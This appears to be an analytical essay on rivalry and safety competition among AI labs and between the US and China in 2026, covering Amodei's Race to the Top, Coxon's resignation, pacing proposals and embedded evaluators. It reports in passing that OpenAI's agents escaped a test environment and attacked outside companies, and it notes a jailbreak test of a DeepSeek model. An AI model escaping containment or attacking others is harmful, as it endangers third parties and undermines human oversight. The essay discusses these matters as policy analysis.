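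In Amodei's account, Anthropic sets an example, and market-like forces push the rest of the industry to follow. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its detailed analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Good practices attract talent, and rivals who lose recruits have to respond. He tells people who accept a job because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

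He says the Race to the Top works better from the front, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

His denial is about other companies, though. He does want to win the race against authoritarian states, and in the same essay he argues against stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

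### Whether it is coming anyway

The first premise is about whether powerful AI will arrive, but the risk depends a good deal on when. Jacob Coxon pressed this point after he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Coxon, 27, had researched model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his departure in a series of posts that more than 100 million people saw overnight, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really taken in what was at stake (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

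A week later, Coxon took questions on X. 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report based on *Business Insider*, gives his answers. He argued that if the race is inevitable, you shouldn't join it. He said that Anthropic, believing a race toward recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors) was inevitable, had largely started the recent one, and that OpenAI then had to drop projects such as its video generator Sora to keep up. If he's right, the belief that AI was coming anyway helped speed up its arrival. He had joined Anthropic only that July, so he saw little of its decisions from inside, but he had been at OpenAI when, by his account, it was reacting to Anthropic's decisions.

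The history of large language models gives him some support. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to scale it up greatly, and Google merged its two main AI groups only after ChatGPT alarmed the company. Without OpenAI, the scaling-up would probably have happened later, but it seems much less likely that it would never have happened, since Google had the invention, the chips and the money.

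Amodei replies that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about aligning powerful models from the weak ones they had then. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capability, could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, speeding up AI development in the early years did little harm to safety.

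That holds only if the early speed-up brought the whole timetable forward without shortening the dangerous part, and it may well have shortened that part too. Early successes attracted investors and competitors who are still there and make it harder to slow down now. Governments could also have used the extra years to prepare, even if safety researchers could have learned little from the models of the time.

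### Who the careful developer is

Nearly every founder thought that their lab would be more careful than the one they feared. Some of these judgments are compatible, since OpenAI could be safer than Google, and Anthropic safer than OpenAI. Others conflict, since Musk prefers xAI to OpenAI and OpenAI's leaders presumably disagree. Even DeepMind, which many of the others feared, had a founder who worried about AI risk early. Shane Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

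There is also a selection effect. Suppose ten groups, all equally careful, are thinking of starting a lab, and each slightly misjudges how careful it is compared with the existing labs. The groups that go ahead will mostly be those that overrated themselves. So a founder's sincere belief that their lab would be safer is weaker evidence than it looks.

But some differences between the companies are visible from outside. Coxon himself thought that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better than OpenAI's. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) describes how Anthropic went to court with the US Defense Department after refusing to lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That was expensive, and it's decent evidence about the company's aims, but weaker evidence about whether it can keep control of its systems. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company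 Hugging Face, and Amodei concedes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

If distrust were a founder's only motive, joining the feared lab and improving it would often make more sense than competing with it. One commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* noticed that founders like Musk seem to have little sincere interest in doing so, and suggested that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing themselves and believe they can do it better than anyone. Anthropic's founders can answer that they tried working inside OpenAI and left. In November 2023, after firing Altman, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the top job or a merger, and he declined both. Dubach takes this as a sign that safety really was the motive. Perhaps it was, but someone worried only about the race should have wanted a merger, since it would have removed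 a competitor. The board was in crisis and reinstated Altman within days, so the offer may not have been worth much.

### If nobody can build it safely

The second premise also holds only if a careful developer gets safer results, and good intentions may not be enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon's posts by agreeing with them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

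It matters a great deal which lab wins if a careful one would avoid disaster 95% of the time and a careless one 60%, but hardly at all if the figures are 10% and 5%. Amodei is confident that it matters. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

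Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the verdict on the company depends on how hard the problems are. If they are hard but within reach of Anthropic's approach, the company looks great. If they are much harder than that, things look grim for everyone, and even the best of the labs may not be good enough. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argues that Anthropic's own early writing committed it to taking the pessimistic possibility seriously, and that it hasn't acted accordingly.

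Coxon thought the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he proposes slowing down without halting training. The blogger paddo concludes that they agree about the danger and disagree about who should control the technology. That seems partly right, since Coxon also objected to private companies making such decisions alone, which a safer private company wouldn't fix. But Amodei rejects a halt because he fears authoritarian states, so they also disagree about how likely those states are to stop. Coxon thinks Anthropic's leaders are too suspicious of both the Chinese and American governments and don't believe negotiations can succeed.

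### Whether influence needs capability

The third premise has some merit. Safety researchers learn most from the strongest models, and companies pay attention to rivals who take their customers and recruits. A lab with weak models has nothing to lose by publishing an excellent safety policy, so its example wouldn't show a leading lab that a company can be both safe and commercially successful.

But outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have influence without building frontier systems, though METR can examine frontier models closely only because their developers are willing to let it in. Individuals can have influence too. Coxon's posts reached far more people than most company safety reports do, although he got that audience partly because of where he had worked. These cases suggest that capability helps a lot with influence inside the industry and much less with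 influence over the public.

A developer may not need to lead, either. In a footnote, Amodei writes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. A lab could therefore follow closely, keeping much of the influence while doing less to speed up the field. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company planned to do this by releasing only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and according to the critic it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

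A close follower has less money, though, and chips are expensive. Karpathy objected in 2018 that OpenAI couldn't afford to stay relevant on donations. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first big funding round in 2021 and $30 billion in one round in February 2026, and investors don't usually put that much into a company that promises to stay second. The need for money pushes a careful lab toward the front, whatever its founders intended.

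### When entering the race lowers the risk

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A careful developer can be safer than its rivals and still make the world more dangerous by joining, if it makes the rivals less careful. Let r be the rivals' safety level if it stays out, s its own safety level, and p its chance of winning. Let c be the change in the rivals' safety that its entry causes, positive if they become more careful. The overall risk falls if

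p(s − r) + (1 − p)c > 0

Suppose the chance of a safe outcome is 0.6 if a rival wins and 0.8 if the careful lab wins, and the careful lab has a 20% chance of winning. Its chance of winning then reduces the risk by four percentage points. If its entry also makes the rivals five points less safe, the whole gain disappears. If it makes them five points safer, the gain doubles. A lab with a small chance of winning therefore does most of its good or harm through its effect on rivals, so Amodei is right to emphasize the Race to the Top. Even a lab with no chance of winning could do good by making its rivals safer.

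Competition can also make the careful lab less safe. If its own safety slips from 0.8 to 0.7, the first part halves, and making the rivals two and a half points less safe is enough to cancel what remains. Dubach cites a report in *Time* that Anthropic replaced its main safety pledge with a non-binding framework in 2026.

Enmity gives founders a reason to enter even when doing so adds to the risk of disaster. Suppose a founder has e = 0.5, and every lab, including the founder's, has a safety level of 0.6 and a 20% chance of winning. Under the payoffs of the original race, this founder gains from entering unless it makes the rivals more than 15 points less safe, which would raise the risk of disaster from 40% to 52%. A founder with e = 0 and the same lab would enter only if it made the rivals safer. Founders who fear a rival's values, rather than its carelessness, can therefore have good reasons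 of their own to start a lab that leaves everyone else worse off.

In most of the race models described earlier, an extra competitor makes rivals less careful, which would make c negative. The early record mostly fits this. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That made researchers more expensive, but it doesn't show that anyone became less careful. ChatGPT's effect on Google was closer to what the models describe, as was Anthropic's effect on OpenAI, if Coxon is right. But the models leave out the possibility that developers follow a rival's good example, so they can't rule out a Race to the Top.

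### What would show that entry made rivals safer

The best-known evidence for the Race to the Top is that rivals have adopted similar safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but Dubach points out that the companies may have been responding to the same regulatory pressure. The British government had asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023.

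Dubach suggests judging whether the Race to the Top is working by whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities, and he thought the evidence up to May 2026 leaned toward capabilities spreading faster. The comparison is a useful measure of how the industry is doing, but it doesn't isolate Anthropic's effect. Rivals could be more careful than they would have been without Anthropic even if capabilities spread faster, and safety practices could spread faster for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

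Safety practices that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a competitor's influence. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more capable models are usually also better at doing what users intend. If so, companies would adopt some safety techniques just to sell a better product. But a company makes a sacrifice when it holds back a finished model for safety testing or lets in outsiders who can publish what they find. If it starts doing this soon after a competitor does, without a legal requirement or government request, the competitor's example is a likely cause.

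It is hard to tell whether a rival has adopted a safety practice because of Anthropic. One example is the use of embedded evaluators, outside experts with the access of an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in his September 2026 essay, and later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. Anthropic may have influenced the accord. But once the White House backs the idea, a rival that adopts it might be following the government or Anthropic, or responding to the public alarm after Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face.

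Internal documents would help more. Amodei's claim about recruits is specific enough to check. If it's true, there should be messages in which managers at OpenAI and Google told colleagues that they were losing candidates over some safety practice and ought to match it. The Musk lawsuit made public the private worries of OpenAI's founders about DeepMind, and another lawsuit might do the same for messages like these.

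Comparing companies could also help show whether Anthropic's influence works mostly through recruits. If it does, that influence should be strong at OpenAI and Google, which compete for the same people, and weak at Chinese labs, which mostly don't. But pressure from the American government could produce the same pattern, since it would fall mainly on American labs. The comparison would therefore need a practice that no government had asked for.

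Finally, if rivals copy Anthropic when it tightens its rules, some of them should also relax theirs when it loosens its own, as it did when it gave up its main pledge. If rivals then dropped their rules, that would be evidence that Anthropic's example moves the industry, including toward looser rules, while any that kept them would be a sign that they had other reasons for adopting them.

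## How AI companies have treated rivals in practice

In 2018, OpenAI made a promise that would have required it to stop competing, so the promise is a useful starting point for judging enmity by conduct.

### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed in the next two years.

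The two conditions on the rival remove most of the reasons for wanting to beat it. A safety-conscious rival gives little cause for distrust, and a value-aligned one would use its AI for much the same ends. The remaining reasons are money, credit and the wish to be first. OpenAI promised to give those up, and so to act as if its enmity toward that kind of rival were close to zero. The promise did not limit its enmity toward other rivals, such as Google.

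A simple example shows roughly how low e has to be for OpenAI to want to keep its promise. Suppose OpenAI and a rival are level. If both keep competing, each wins half the time, and the hurry limits both to a safety level of 0.8. If OpenAI stops and helps, the rival is certain to win, and without the hurry its safety level is 0.9. To OpenAI, helping is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) and competing is worth 0.8 − 0.4e, so helping is better only if e is below 0.2. A company with a higher e could make the promise sincerely while winning was still far off, then no longer want to keep it when the time came.

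The condition was also easy to avoid, because it applied only if a rival came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them had an even chance of building AGI within two years, the others would probably have nearly the same chance, and OpenAI could say that no rival had come close first.

### The principles of April 2026

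On April 26, 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*. They don't include the promise to step aside. The closest statement is that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

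However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-August 2026, with the promise intact. OpenAI therefore had two public statements of principle, and only the older one contained the promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he didn't mention the promise or explain its absence.

A company gives up much less by working with rivals for a while than by stepping aside, because each lab keeps its chance of winning. The same was true in the game with two labs, where neither gained by breaking a mutual agreement to be careful as long as e was below 0.45. So one would expect this change if OpenAI's enmity had risen from near zero to somewhere in the middle of the scale.

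We would also expect this if e had always been intermediate and the promise had become harder to keep. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with little to lose by stopping. By 2026 it had investors, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and would have struggled to explain to buyers that it might one day hand its work to a competitor.

Altman has hinted at a third explanation. In a blog post from the same month, quoted by Desmarais, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Musk used the same image against DeepMind in 2015. Someone who believes this shouldn't want to help any single project reach AGI, however careful it is. Altman's e is low if he would object just as much to OpenAI having the ring, and high if he thinks OpenAI's victory would spread power while a rival's would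 concentrate it. The principles fit either reading.

### Tests, customers and staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes kept safety work separate from business. In the summer of 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Publishing the first finding suggests that Anthropic was not just trying to make its rival look careless. Also that August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

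Tests like these can affect how much AI companies distrust each other. If Anthropic's leaders accepted the results, they had less reason to think an OpenAI win would be more dangerous than their own. The results didn't change what either company stood to gain by winning.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking advertising in chatbots, soon after OpenAI announced it would test ads in ChatGPT. Altman called Anthropic's ads dishonest. The same month, as Desmarais recounts, Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI, which led the government to label it a supply-chain risk. On February 28, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War. Some users then boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude.

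The Pentagon deal looks the most like enmity of all these episodes. Anthropic had suffered for taking a stand on how its models could be used, and OpenAI made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic for that stand by taking the contract. But OpenAI would have had the same reason to take it even if it had wished Anthropic well, since the government is a large customer and somebody was going to serve it. OpenAI's managers may also have found the terms acceptable.

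Financial motives explain the companies' other treatment of rivals fairly easily. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, OpenAI told some of its investors in a note that its early spending on computing gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). Investors want to know who will win, so any company in OpenAI's position would have written something similar.

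Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes the rivalry between the two companies as bitter and suggests that generative AI might not have boomed so quickly without it. This fits the race models, in which a stronger wish to win makes every developer move faster, but the account doesn't distinguish the effect of personal bitterness from that of the money at stake.

AI companies also hire each other's staff. In 2025, Meta hired the researcher Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI. Altman said Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million during the same recruiting drive. Poaching raises a rival's costs, but the hiring company mostly wants the researcher. The people who move evidently don't regard their new employer as an enemy. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI developer. Chen and Li's volunteers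 were much less envious of people in their own group, and researchers at rival American labs may come close to being one group.

### The July statement

In July 2026, Zhao and Schulman were among 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers warned that AI could soon speed up its own development so much that no one could understand or control the results. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow every company and country together, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools.

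The signers included people who decide what their companies do. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research at OpenAI, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause.

Still, signing is very weak evidence about enmity. Like Hassabis and Amodei's support in January for a joint pause, it fits an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well. The signers also asked for tools, not a slowdown, so signing committed no company to anything.

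The statement may have mattered more for what the signers learned about each other. Schulman wrote that he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it. In an assurance game, such knowledge can lead rivals to choose restraint, though a signature doesn't show that a rival would keep to an agreement. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

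Meanwhile, OpenAI had slowed down on its own. After its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), the company said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. A company whose own system has attacked outsiders has legal and commercial reasons to pause and investigate, whatever it thinks of its rivals. Still, if e had been very high, OpenAI would have been more tempted to keep training while it investigated.

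### Amodei's plan and its endorsers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would host embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to hosting them immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

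Evaluators mostly reduce distrust between companies. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and a company that can check its rivals' promises has less to fear from slowing down itself. That can be enough in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather keep racing even if its rivals slowed down, the evaluators' reports would also have to lead to penalties for companies that break their promises.

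Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows equally, each keeps its place. Such a plan should appeal to a company whether or not it minds losing to a rival, so support for it is weak evidence of low enmity. Willingness to slow down more than rivals would be stronger evidence.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development. He said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Their agreement is more striking because the two men had spent much of the spring facing each other in court. But Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. Musk's enmity seems to differ a great deal between Anthropic and OpenAI, which he has sued,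 and a single e for the whole industry would not show this.

The timing suggests other motives too. The essay appeared four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, during what Berkowitz calls a surge of public and congressional outrage. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said that the shift toward safety would have downsides but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. That is partly a commercial argument, and a reasonable one, since companies that lose public confidence can expect stricter laws.

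Some critics thought Anthropic was trying to lock in a lead. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. In the autumn, Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department stop a lab from training or using a model that might cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected that such rules would burden newcomers and amount to regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

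The critics may be right that such rules would favor the leading labs, but that doesn't show why those labs want them. A leading lab with no enmity toward its rivals might want the same rules because it feared that a careless newcomer would cause a disaster. The critics' explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic resisted rules that fell hardest on itself, but it has mostly asked for more oversight of the leading labs.

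### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so an agreement to develop products more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and he wants an American antitrust waiver.

Antitrust law stops companies from agreeing to slow down, but not from slowing down alone. It could therefore be a real obstacle for developers in an assurance game, who would slow down together if they could arrange it, and an excuse for those who don't want to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, which makes it harder for OpenAI to use that excuse.

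The day before the essay appeared, *Fortune*'s editor asked Altman why he didn't get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to work out a plan. He answered, "I think that will happen." He also said that neither egos nor the profit motive should get in the way (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He had told employees that week that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other labs, though he wasn't sure all of them would agree.

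Later that autumn, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to open at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support the embedded evaluators and set rules for reporting incidents. The companies disagreed about whether it should run safety tests itself or leave them to outsiders. Such a body could greatly reduce distrust, but a common rule on speed would have to come from elsewhere.

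### What Altman told his staff

In October, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the AI race could end in three ways. The Information first reported this in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and the details here come from a Chinese summary by 龙, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*. In the first ending, an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites would enforce safety standards. In the second, the main labs would merge into a single institution, an idea Altman credited to Hassabis. In the third, the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its gains to take computing power away from everyone else and melt its rivals' chips. Altman favored the first and called the third obviously bad, saying he had included it only for completeness.

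Merging the labs should appeal most to a developer with no enmity, because it would end the race. But Altman's preference for the agency isn't good evidence of enmity. He has backed a similar body since 2023, and someone who worries about concentrated power has reason to dislike one giant lab.

Altman also said that the first two options need large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI can't yield in the competition for now. The Charter had promised that OpenAI would yield unilaterally, but by October 2026 the company would do so only together with others, if at all. That position, too, fits either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

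Some employees took the third ending as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Altman had named it after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has ties to some of Anthropic's leading figures. If they understood him correctly, he was worried about what Anthropic would do if it won, which is enmity in the strict sense. But the account comes from anonymous people describing how colleagues interpreted a speech, so the most one can conclude is that some OpenAI staff find the suspicion plausible.

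### November's disputes

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). "I don't know," he said, adding that he thought Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He said the race "in the fog of war" was bad and asked for more caution.

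The remark could have put off some buyers of Anthropic's shares, and Altman must have known that. But a hostile rival would surely have said something worse. Altman was answering a direct question, and he said the same about Anthropic's view of his own company.

Not knowing how safe a rival is differs from distrusting it. Suppose Altman expects a safety level of 0.8 from OpenAI and thinks Anthropic's is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1. The average is also 0.8, so his uncertainty gives him no reason to prefer his own win, and at e = 0 his effective enmity is zero. It becomes a reason to race only if he guesses pessimistically, as people often do about competitors. Ignorance about a rival does more damage by leaving a company unable to tell whether the rival has slowed down.

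A week later the argument turned to what the rivals wanted. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some people at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, according to *Newsweek*, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes.

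If Altman and Wang really believed the report, that belief would justify a high e, because they would see Anthropic's success as a disaster even if its AI did exactly what Anthropic wanted, much as Musk felt about Larry Page. Amodei's denial suggests that the leaders agree about which outcome would be bad but disagree about whether Anthropic is heading for it. A desire for publicity would explain Altman and Wang's reaction at least as well. Most Americans want AI kept under human control, so a chief executive risks little by defending that position, and doing so made a newly listed competitor look extreme.

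### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights, which a thief could use to run it, and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones.

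Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. At the odds in Gan's main scenario, if three labs were tied, a six-week delay would cut the delayed lab's chance of winning from 33% to 31%.

Suppose every lab's safety level is 0.8. At e = 0.5, the delay is worthwhile if it makes the lab's own AI about 3 percentage points safer. At e = 1, it needs to make the AI about 6 points safer, which is a modest gain for a period devoted to alignment and security. So even a company that considered a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster might have chosen to delay.

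Anthropic probably gave up less than that, because its other research continued during the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think their model understates the effect a little. If Anthropic also lost three days in the race, the delay would reduce the chance of winning for a lab level with its rival by less than a fifth of a percentage point. At e = 1, an AI half a percentage point safer would make up for that loss.

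The forecasters expect more from the 14-day wait. They predict that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, which the group thinks would delay these milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The large effect would therefore come from a rule that also bound Anthropic's rivals. Lifland commends Amodei for writing the essay but would rather see AI companies pause their research and development as soon as possible.

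Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic changed its plans to pause pretraining. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public announcement would invite an insider to expose the delay if it were a sham. That seems right, and the evaluators now working inside the company make a sham riskier still. But Anthropic could still have exaggerated to a smaller degree, if the delay was real but happened to fall at a convenient time.

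Another commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If Anthropic expects things to go well 80% of the time when it builds AI quickly and 60% of the time when anyone else does, he wrote, stopping alone is a bad bet. His argument depends entirely on the gap between those figures, which give an effective enmity of 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25, even if Anthropic feels no hostility towards its rivals.

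The delay is evidence against the most extreme view of Anthropic, that it would never give up a day for safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company's standards are still far too low, but concedes that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage. He adds that at other times it doesn't, and that it is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. Pausing model launches, which Amodei also lists among Anthropic's voluntary steps, may be a better sign of sacrifice than the training delay, since an unreleased product earns nothing. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, so it also risked disappointing new shareholders, though some of them may have bought the shares because of its reputation for caution.

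### The cryptography statement

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and said they would strengthen safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Both also rescheduled the move of their own systems to newer, unaffected cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

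The joint statement was a rare one (Ma 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*), and it shows that the two companies can act together within months when they face the same danger. But neither had much to gain by acting alone. They could not have sold the weaknesses openly or gained many customers by announcing them first, and an attack on the internet's security would have hurt both. In the terms of the race models, the winner's advantage, W, was close to zero, which leaves even bitter rivals little reason not to cooperate. The government's involvement gave them another reason to cooperate and probably eased any antitrust worries.

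The companies also wrote that AI is advancing quickly and that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Having a common adversary may have made it easier for two bitter competitors to sign the same document.

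## National rivalry: the United States and China

American AI companies that compete bitterly with each other mostly agree about China. Amodei and Altman both argue that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, and the Trump administration limits the chips that Chinese companies can buy. If e is close to 1 between any rivals in AI, it is probably between these two countries.

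### The case that democracies must lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the argument most fully. Anthropic describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and the Chinese Communist Party uses them for repression, warfare and hacking.

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and arrest others, and Anthropic thinks this has limited how far repression can go. Powerful AI could do the work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications on a large scale.

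How bad a defeat would be depends heavily on whether such a system could ever end. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers or police stopped obeying, but machines might never stop obeying. If a Chinese win led to a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could remove, one could reasonably consider it nearly as bad as a disaster, and e would be close to 1. A defeat that people could reverse after thirty years would be a much smaller loss.

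Anthropic also expects AI to change the military balance. It argues that a government could deploy a model's new abilities within weeks, and that a lead in AI would extend to chips, biotechnology and materials. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built an equivalent first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

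None of these harms depends on an accident, so Anthropic's objection to authoritarian government is enmity rather than distrust. Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and worries about any powerful authoritarian state with frontier AI, so its enmity toward China would presumably fall if China became a democracy.

The paper also contains a good deal of distrust. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These compliance rates measure how easily people can misuse a model, so they don't show whether Chinese labs are more likely to lose control of one.

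Distrust adds little to enmity when e is already high. Suppose Americans expect a safety level of 0.8 from their own labs and 0.6 from Chinese ones. If e is 0.8, their effective enmity is 0.85. If e is 0.1, it is about 0.33, and more than two thirds of that comes from distrust. Better safety practices in China would therefore do a lot to reassure Americans with a low e but hardly anything to reassure those with a high one.

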